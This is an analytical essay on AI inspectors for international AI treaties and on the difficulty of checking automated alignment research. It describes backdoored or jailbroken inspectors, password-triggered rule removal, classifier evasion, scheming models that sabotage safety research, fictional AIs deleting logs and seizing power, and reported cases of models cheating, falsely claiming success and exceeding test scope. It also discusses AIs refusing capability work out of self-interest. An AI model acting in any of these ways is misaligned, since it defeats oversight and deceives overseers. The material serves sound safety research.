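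## When the inspector is itself an AI system

Outside researchers can find loopholes in a draft treaty because they can read it, but they can't read an AI company's training code, data or model weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does). A state that showed these to a rival's inspectors would give away what it most wanted to protect. Under several proposals, an AI system would instead examine the material and release only a verdict.

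### Reading secrets and releasing a verdict

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system does a large amount of work on sensitive data and outputs only a result that reveals nothing sensitive. One example is an "Evaluations Bot", which two countries would design together to test each other's models in a data centre that both trust. Thorough testing can involve repeated experiments and further training of the model, so the tester needs direct access to the weights. Scher and Thiergart think it may be hard to trust a foreign government's employees with that access. They suggest that countries that had designed a bot together could be confident that it contained no backdoor, a hidden mechanism for leaking sensitive data.

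Staffing is another reason to consider AI inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that paid the usual inspector salaries would struggle to hire people who could understand the code.

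*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes trusted models as a substitute for cryptography. With a cryptographic protocol, two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. But such protocols are impractical for questions that are large or hard to specify as an exact calculation. Under the proposal, the private data instead goes to a model that retains nothing afterwards and can send out only answers in an agreed form. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and the exact wording of the question, and the model may answer only "YES" or "NO".

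Duddu and He built the first working version of this idea, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). They run the model in a protected area of a chip that other software on the machine cannot read. The chip signs a message containing a fingerprint of the software and a random number that the user just chose, so nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. Each party can then confirm that the agreed model processed its data. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design does not address attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing or power use.

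### Why outsiders cannot check the verdict

Suppose the Evaluations Bot examines a Chinese model on behalf of the United States and reports that it complies with a treaty. American officials can check the chip's signature, which shows that the agreed bot examined the agreed model. They would have to examine the model themselves to find out whether the bot was right, which is what the arrangement exists to prevent. Chinese engineers can examine it, but the Americans have no reason to believe them. Inspectors could check a list of unmatched chips because each entry led to a buyer and a building, but a verdict of "compliant" includes no such leads.

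In the formula for the highest tolerable chance of sabotage, *d* is 0 when there is no check, so the limit is *R*/*L*. If *R* is 1 and the loss from a hidden violation is 1,000, the limit is 0.001, half that of the invented safety assessment. On these figures, a one-word verdict from a treaty inspector requires more trust in motives than a piece of alignment research does. The verdict is narrow only because it omits the details someone would need to check it.

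Violations that the inspector misses are hard to spot even in open records, and secrecy also makes false accusations hard to disprove. If the bot reports a violation, China may be able to clear itself only by revealing the model. A system that wanted the treaty to collapse could therefore accuse a country that had complied.

Researchers who propose these systems acknowledge the problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that models capable enough for some of this work "may not be trustworthy", and that a misaligned system deployed to secure a verification regime may sabotage it. Shumailov and colleagues assume a trustworthy and capable model, and describe their guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. Duddu and He also rely on the underlying model to answer correctly.

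The inspected party may also try to fool an honest inspector, and it writes everything the inspector reads. It could hide a jailbreak, which is text crafted to make a model ignore its rules, in its code. Shumailov and colleagues point out a related dilemma. Secure hardware can fully prove which model is running only if the parties can see that model, so in practice they need one with public weights. But anyone with the weights can search in private for inputs that deceive the model.

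### Agents built to obey the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, designed to follow instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Before accepting a task, an agent would look for provisions that the task might breach and weigh the plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of the treaty's arbitration body. It would then estimate how likely a breach was, and refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed limit. For instance, it should refuse to disguise a forbidden training run as weather forecasting. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that commitments backed by such agents would largely enforce themselves and require less intrusive inspection.

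AI systems are already fairly good at the legal work. The article cites an experiment in which AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court competition received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. The main technical worries in the article are about whether agents would apply this skill faithfully. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Others give explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. For example, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found models that correctly described how to identify customary international law but had not used that method. An agent might also favour strained interpretations that suit its own government.

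One response in the article is that the two states could test the agents until both accept the agents' interpretations, without knowing how the agents reason, since people cannot read a judge's mind either. But this works only if the agents behave the same way after the tests as they did during them. Each state would also need proof that the other was still running the agreed agent.

Scher and Thiergart consider a very similar measure, in which countries agree to train their models not to help violate international agreements. They think that with a large effort, researchers could probably make this work for the models of their time within a few years. For sufficiently advanced systems, they think it may be as hard as alignment, and they estimate that it would take "1–100? years".

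Their reasons go beyond the general difficulty of alignment. A government that wants to cheat could train its model to drop the rule when someone enters a password, or remove the rule by further training. Research on preventing such retraining mostly assumes an attacker with less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the original training, but a state might use more than the original amount if it could do so secretly. Treaties also change, so the model has to accept real amendments while resisting attempts to persuade it to abandon the rules.

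Using treaty-following agents to restrain AI development depends directly on the agents' motives. A treaty meant to give researchers time to solve alignment can't rely on advanced agents that already have to be aligned, although the method may be useful with weaker ones.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, contains an extreme example. In one of its endings, the superintelligent AIs of the United States and China propose to end an arms race by having both countries replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it together, supposedly to want both nations to flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States installs it on all the chips that ran the old model, and China does much the same. But the two AIs have built it to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it kills most of humanity.

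The story illustrates a gap in the case for jointly designed inspectors. Joint design protects each country from the other only if people do the designing or can check what their AI systems have designed. The story is not evidence that its events would happen, and Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation between the two AIs implausible because one is much more powerful and they would struggle to negotiate.

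### Planting violations to test the inspector

Countries could test an AI inspector by giving it code or models that contain known violations. In a simple test with known answers, Shumailov and colleagues generated a thousand random networks of points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, whether each was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. The model recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings, and 17 per cent of those it approved were wrong. Current models are far more capable, but a test like this can still expose an incompetent inspector before anyone relies on it.

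The same model was better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself. This is a reason to have AI write the checking software, as in compute accounting, wherever people can state exactly what needs to be checked.

For less exact questions, a perfect score is stronger evidence when more violations have been planted. An inspector that misses 5 per cent of violations has a probability of 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent, of catching all of 59 independent examples. If an inspector does catch all 59, its users can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of violations like those. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, they need 299 examples, and it must catch them all.

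The calculation assumes the inspector treats real violations like planted ones. As with planted treaty loopholes, it may not if it recognises the tests. A backdoor could also make it approve any code containing a phrase known only to one government. Testers can make planted cases harder to recognise by mixing them into real inspections. For example, the inspected state could hide violations in copies of its own code and deposit a sealed list of them with a third party. But the state would have no reason to plant a violation using the trick it meant to use itself.

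### An inspector for each side

If neither government trusts a shared inspector, each could send its own AI system to examine the other's secrets. Arms control offers plenty of precedent for separate inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, using a database from Uppsala University that covers the years 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same database but count 33 treaties.)

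| Type of agreement | Parties inspect each other | A body created by the treaty or an existing outside body inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral (61 mechanisms) | 95% | 5% |
| Multilateral (38 mechanisms) | 53% | 47% |

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet city of Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

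A shared Evaluations Bot would therefore be unusual for two rivals. The figures cover what states agreed to, not which kind of inspector caught more cheating. But one likely reason to send your own inspectors is that you know whose side they are on.

A government that sends its own AI system gets only part of this benefit. It no longer has to worry that its rival put a backdoor in the inspector, but it can't be as sure of the system's loyalty as it would be of its own officers'. The two governments' systems might share a hidden aim because their developers trained them in similar ways, or the systems might protect other AI models, as some have done in tests described later. The state under inspection will also want strict limits on what a foreign AI system can send out after reading its models' weights.

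The two systems may also disagree. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional variation on *AI 2027*, the US government orders two companies' AI systems to investigate each other. One, which is misaligned, deletes incriminating evidence from its logs and draws attention to the other's most suspicious behaviour, leaving human experts with ambiguous results. The experts still judge the first system more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders it shut down. In the story, the two investigations produce useful evidence, but people have to work out which system to believe.

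Larger groups of states have often given disputes of this kind to institutions. International bodies ran only 21 per cent of the mechanisms in the Uppsala data, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, in which inspectors look into a suspected breach. An international body could help settle a dispute between two AI inspectors, but without access to the secret evidence it could only compare their verdicts.

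### One-bit verdicts and devices that people can take apart

Allowing an inspector to answer only "yes" or "no" limits how much it can leak. One verdict a day for a year comes to 365 bits, or about 46 bytes, whereas the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB. The parties still have to agree on the questions in advance, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million. The restriction also doesn't make the answers true, because the inspector can still say "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

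Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that the object is genuine, and the state wants to hide its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique* (2017), which tests one way of measuring warheads, describes a common approach called the information barrier. Electronics or software conceals the raw measurements and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) sets three requirements for warhead inspection: it must accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and reveal no secrets. A device that always showed "pass" would accept every real warhead and reveal no secrets, but it would also accept every hoax. According to the same paper, fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for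 more than fifty years.

The device also has to satisfy both sides. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the inspector needs to know that nobody has tampered with the device, while the host needs to know that it is safe and does not leak information. These needs conflict because a host that examines the device gets a chance to tamper with it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who used their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and the host stored it between uses.

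*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an information barrier moves the problem of verification from the warhead to the device. An ordinary digital device contains chips with millions of components, too small for X-rays to reveal a hidden modification. The team therefore built an analog barrier from about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. Inspectors can X-ray these parts or take samples apart.

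The device relies on different forms of uranium absorbing neutrons of different energies. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so their arrival times reveal their energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of its parts carry the raw signal. In a trial, highly enriched uranium stood in for a genuine warhead and depleted uranium for a hoax, and the counts distinguished the two. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap in a doctored part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

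An AI inspector is much harder to authenticate than a neutron counter. Both governments can compare fingerprints to confirm they have the same model, but they can't tell from its billions of weights how it will treat a particular violation. They also have to consider whether the model has aims of its own, which is not a concern with the counter.

The parties can avoid this problem by asking questions simple enough to settle with simpler instruments. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting only the subsystems of military drones that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force.

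For AI services, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a small classifier, a program that labels each request to a model and the model's reply as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee, working on computers with no outside connection, could then examine those labelled "not permitted". The classifier could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it catches only 5 per cent of forbidden requests and a project needs 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is over 99 per cent, if its misses are independent. But someone who finds a wording that the classifier always misses can make all 100 requests undetected. Scher and Thiergart also note that a ban on anything about cybersecurity is easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations, which requires a more sophisticated classifier.

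People can investigate broader questions, such as whether a company is keeping to a loosely worded safety commitment. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be critical to any agreement that governments need soon, because neither requires new technology. To check secret code, they suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. The host would still have to trust the inspectors with its secrets, and the inspectors would need enough skill to understand the code.

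## Why the results of alignment research are hard to check

Even when alignment researchers publish all their code and data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether their conclusions are right. This differs from an AI inspector's verdict, which outsiders can't check because the evidence behind it is secret. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who hands alignment research to AI systems could confidently release a dangerous model, even if every system involved was trying to help. Its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

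They argue that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers measure proxies for it. Researchers then have to judge what the proxies show, and people judge such questions badly. The developer has to combine many of these judgements into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. If the estimate is wrong, the developer may find out only after deploying the model.

### Proxies for alignment

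Nobody can safely give a new model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They ask the model questions designed to expose dishonesty, look inside it for signals that accompany deception, or train a weaker model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. Others can repeat these experiments and get the same results, but they may still disagree about what the results imply for a stronger model with real power.

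Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback by letting it trade with imaginary money, then trade with real money, then run a company, with each step only somewhat riskier than the last. Griffin suspects that alignment research may have no such intermediate steps.

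An accident in 2026 is a small-scale example of the trade-off between testing AI models safely and testing them realistically. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but tests without internet access are weaker evidence of what a model does when it has it.

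### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task, such as discussing what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer.

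Fuzzy tasks are mainly a problem when they are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps little if they all share the same bias. Identifying a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Few people could say exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but almost everyone recognises one, so they can easily correct a system that gets it wrong.

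Whole sciences have made such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the error because they could keep testing the idea, and Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers correct errors less well in fields such as psychology, where tests are less conclusive. Alignment researchers can also learn from repeated tests, but they can't safely find out whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it.

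Even when results in alignment research are easy to check, they depend on judgments that are not. Suppose an AI system runs a new model through 1,000 simulated conversations and reports that the model lied in three. Anyone can rerun the conversations and count the lies. But the system also chose which situations to simulate, what to count as a lie, and how to keep the model from realising it was being tested. The low count is reassuring only if those choices were good. Reviewers can examine the conversations the system ran, but not the ones it didn't run that would have revealed more lies.

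At first, people would make most of the important fuzzy decisions, setting the goals and interpreting the results. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of these decisions, until the systems invent their own measures of alignment and people act more like a funding body that reviews finished projects. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that uses it. Current systems can be bad at fuzzy decisions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

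### From ten papers to one assessment

The developer eventually needs an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be safe, based on all the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues use "safe" here to mean "not scheming". The estimated risk has to be low and calibrated, so that if a developer gave many models a 1 per cent chance of scheming, about 1 per cent of them would be schemers. If the next model will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

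Suppose an AI system has written ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one correct paper is enough to show that the model is safe. The assessment then fails only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that they are all wrong if it is. To keep each paper's total chance of error at 10 per cent, give each one a further chance *e* of failing for reasons of its own when the assumption is true, so that

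0.05 + 0.95*e* = 0.1,

which makes *e* about 0.053. The chance that all *n* papers are wrong is 0.05 + 0.95*e*^*n*.

| Number of papers | Chance that all are wrong if their errors are independent | Chance that all are wrong if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

With ten papers, the shared assumption makes total failure 500 million times as likely. A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time can't detect this, because each paper has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong with or without the shared assumption. After the second paper, writing more adds almost no protection. An experiment that tested the assumption could help a great deal, but someone would have to notice the assumption before they could test it.

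Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the papers might all assume that one theory of AI behaviour, the "persona selection model", is true. They add that such links can be hard to find, since a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

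Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses Mythos 5 and other models. It rates as "very unlikely" the possibility that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about. It supports this rating with four weaker claims, each that the possibility is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training the new models received, and an alignment assessment of those models.

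Four fairly reassuring claims can together justify a more confident conclusion if they are largely independent. However, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That one problem could make the evidence from both earlier models and the new assessment weaker than it looks.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, an argument that weakens as models become more capable. They relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could examine its reasoning but not repeat the work behind it.

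### Why AI-made errors may be harder to find

Human alignment researchers also rely on proxies and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to find in research done by AI. None of these reasons depends on the AI deceiving anyone.

The most important reason is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. Only the errors that reviewers notice lower a system's score, so training tends to remove only those. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 75 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The system's research has improved, because it now makes only 25 errors, but reviewers miss 80 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent before. If reviewers judge the work by how many errors they find, they will see the number fall from 80 to 5 and think the work is sixteen times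 better, when the total has fallen only fourfold.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues may never look at the name.

Copies of one model share their training and their blind spots, so ten papers they write are more likely to share an error than papers from ten separate teams. There will also be far more papers to check. A reviewer looking for shared assumptions has 45 pairs to compare among ten papers and 499,500 among 1,000. An AI system could pick out the few papers that matter most, but the developer would then depend on its choice. The safety of very advanced systems may also rest on arguments that people can't follow.

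These claims are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent. The tests show that AI systems can present failed work as finished, but the testers caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It may even help that AI mistakes are unfamiliar, since a human reviewer who doesn't share the system's blind spots is a more independent check than another copy of the system.

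### Errors that pass to the next generation

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which a developer builds a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Agent N works with human researchers on the safety of Agent N+1 and helps write an assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, which includes helping to assess Agent N+2. The plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming and that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last.

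An error can survive in this chain even if every agent is honest. If Agent N devises a faulty test of honesty, Agent N+1 may pass it and then use it on Agent N+2. The outcome is worse if the faulty test lets a scheming agent through, because that agent then helps decide whether its successor is safe.

Small risks also add up over generations. If each generation's assessment has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Keeping the total below 5 per cent would require a risk of about 0.5 per cent per generation. These figures are pessimistic because they leave out the chance that someone finds and repairs a mistake along the way.

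However, repairs can come late even when the evidence is in a company's own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. In August, staff identified a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incidents are weak evidence about Claude's motives because it had been told that it was in a simulation, but they show that a developer can overlook relevant behaviour for months.

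A wrong chip ledger is easier to correct than a wrong result in alignment research, because it doesn't shape next year's inspectors, who can ignore it and count the chips again. In the meantime, someone could still train a dangerous model in a data centre the inspectors missed, so the loss may be just as large.

### Carlsmith's case for checkable research

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that people can check much of alignment research by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof, and that the research they can check this way can help them check the rest.

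Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. More of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers propose explanations and test their predictions. Carlsmith cites one experiment in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in other ways. In another, penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating but did not end it. Other researchers can repeat such experiments and test rival explanations. They can also inspect and alter a model's internal workings much more easily than neuroscientists can inspect and alter those of a brain.

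Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new dangers, designing an overall strategy and making the case that a system is safe. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Formal work usually does have a conceptual part, such as deciding whether a theorem's definition of "honesty" matches what people mean by the word.

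Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that made it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into its authors' reputations and the review it received. Most real checks combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a far cleverer suspect.

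Anyone can check an AI system's multiplication by redoing it, without knowing anything about the system. But a code review that catches only careless mistakes, like the ledger review tested with random errors, still relies partly on the programmer's good faith.

When people can't evaluate an AI's output well, they can study how it behaves on similar tasks that they can evaluate. For example, they might train it on easy physics problems, see how well it does on harder ones, and use the result to predict its performance on problems too hard for them to mark. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception.

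Carlsmith suggests having AI systems run many experiments on these methods. In one, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce the results with the system's help. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helped readers find them. If a method worked on questions with known answers, people would have some reason to use it on other questions.

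### How far the plan reaches

The plan could make a large share of alignment research checkable, but the last step still depends on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even if a method helps with string theory, people can't directly measure whether it also helps with a task whose results they can't evaluate. A system might learn to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests perfectly, but if those tests don't measure honesty, that skill won't help anyone design a better test.

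The evidence is also hard to combine. People can break a hard question into smaller ones, or have two AI systems debate it and look for the weakest step. But in an overall safety assessment, the smaller answers are probabilities that depend on one another. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of this kind have no satisfactory way to combine them. Even if people held a debate about each of the ten papers and judged it well, they would not have tested the assumption the papers share.

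Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. But his first target is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not a superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach this target without major conceptual advances that they can't test. He also thinks experiments can be useful even though nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power, just as a person can be confident, before handing a friend a knife, that the friend won't attack anyone with it.

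That confidence comes from long experience with people, and experience with AI systems may not carry over so well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives one reason for doubt, arguing that the misaligned behaviour found so far is the easy kind because people can readily verify that it is misaligned. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known problems but warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

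Griffin says the disagreement may depend on how much of what researchers learn from present systems will apply to superhuman ones, and on whether capabilities will grow smoothly or in jumps. Gradual growth helps Carlsmith's plan because each new model will be similar to those on which researchers have tested their methods. The two sides agree on much of the work to be done. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing AI systems on research finished after their training data ends, and on tasks that experts can judge but novices can't.

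Carlsmith partly supports the claim that restraint work is easier to check than alignment research. He worries less about evaluating AI work on cybersecurity, forecasting or on-chip monitoring than about evaluating conceptual alignment research, though he thinks risk evaluation may be as hard because it overlaps with alignment. Forecasting doesn't fit neatly in this list, since he also names futurism as a typical conceptual field. Anyone can score a forecast about next month once the month is over, but a treaty may depend on a forecast about the next decade, which can't be scored for years.

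### Good motives are not enough

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, so their argument is about honest mistakes rather than sabotage. The earlier formula for tolerable doubt leaves such mistakes out. Suppose a safety assessment has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious honest error, reviewers catch half of such errors, and a missed one causes a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. If people will accept an expected loss of at most 1, they should reject the assessment even when they are certain that the system means well.

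Good motives are therefore not enough for alignment research, but this doesn't mean that alignment research requires more trust in motives than restraint work does. A perfect lie detector would remove any doubt about whether the system believed its ten papers, but the chance that their shared assumption was false would still be 5 per cent. To reduce that chance, people need systems with better judgement or better ways to test the systems' conclusions.

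The argument supports the claim about motives indirectly. If reviewers miss honest errors, a system could sabotage the research with deliberate errors that look the same. The past behaviour of a system that might be scheming is also much weaker evidence, because it may behave well on the tasks reviewers can evaluate to win their trust on the others. Carlsmith concludes that people would then have to rely on strong checks of the output, so he is more optimistic about getting safe experimental and formal work from a scheming system than safe conceptual work. Even a strong check wouldn't reveal good ideas that the system withheld.

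## Whether a misaligned system would have reason to sabotage either kind of work

A system that can spoil work unnoticed still needs a reason to do it, and that reason may be stronger for some kinds of work than others. Carlsmith uses the term "differential sabotage" for the possibility that power-seeking AI systems would deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work properly, including work that makes AI more capable. They would do this because they don't want people to keep AI under control. A model's good record as a programmer would then be weak evidence of how it handles safety research.

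A misaligned system could have the same motive to sabotage restraint work as alignment research. Suppose it wants a more powerful AI to take control one day. A treaty that stops people from building that AI would defeat that plan, and so would research that gives the new AI different goals. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith has similar worries about scheming in restraint work, but adds that sabotage is harder to get away with where people can evaluate the work better.

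Alignment research also threatens a misaligned system more directly. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes CoCo-Q, a hypothetical misaligned model in 2028 that is too weak to take over. CoCo-Q mostly does what people ask, but it sabotages alignment research and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), mainly to stop people from developing methods that could expose it or change its goals. A chip ledger can't do either of those things, and it affects the system only through what governments do with it, such as halting a training run, which a misaligned system might welcome.

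### The case that a misaligned system would want restraint

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that AI systems have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable AI. Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal because doing so earned it rewards. This first AI then trains a stronger AI on the same objective. The stronger AI discovers that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but it competes with the first AI for metal.

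Goals have drifted like this in experiments. Salib cites a program that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let it open more chests. When researchers moved the program to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

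According to Salib, whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because each seems harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. A system of roughly human ability would therefore want to wait until it could pass on its goals, and Salib predicts that progress would level off at that point if the decision were up to AI systems. Several such systems might also work together to stop human developers, for example by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. They would then be sabotaging capability research, which is the opposite of the pattern that worries Carlsmith.

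Manheim makes a similar case in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay written largely for future AI systems. Manheim argues that a model helping to build the next one isn't improving itself, because the company will discard it once the replacement is ready. A commenter on the essay recalls a tabletop exercise in which all the AIs were misaligned and refused to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they doubted that they could control the result. Such games are only indirect evidence of what an AI would do, since they show what people expect it to do.

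If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual opposing view, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib answers that it helps only if the improved AI keeps the same goal. Another of Manheim's commenters thinks it often would, because an AI that matched the best human researchers could choose its own training material and build on the methods that had produced it, becoming much more capable without changing its values very much. If so, such an AI has little reason to want a pause.

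Competition weakens Salib's argument too. A system may conclude, as human developers do now, that if it refuses to build a successor, another company's AI will build one anyway. Manheim also concedes that companies can punish refusals or keep retraining a model until it complies.

### When a system would prefer a freeze

Salib mostly discusses systems that can choose whether to improve themselves. A weaker system, such as CoCo-Q, expects people to replace it regardless of what it wants. Whether it would welcome a freeze on AI development depends on what it expects from people and from its successor.

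A simple model makes the choice clearer. Let *h* be how much of what it wants the system gets if people stay in control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *t* be the chance that a successor takes over if development continues, and *s* the chance that a successor that takes over shares the system's goals. Assume that a freeze prevents any takeover, that a successor with the same goals gives the system everything it wants, and that one with different goals gives it nothing. The system then expects *h* from a freeze, and from continued development it expects

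*ts* + (1 − *t*)*h*.

The freeze is better for the system by *t*(*h* − *s*), so the system prefers it whenever *h* is greater than *s*. The chance of a takeover, *t*, affects only how strong that preference is. If people would give the system 5 per cent of what it wants (*h*), it favours a freeze when *s* is 2 per cent and opposes one when *s* is 20 per cent.

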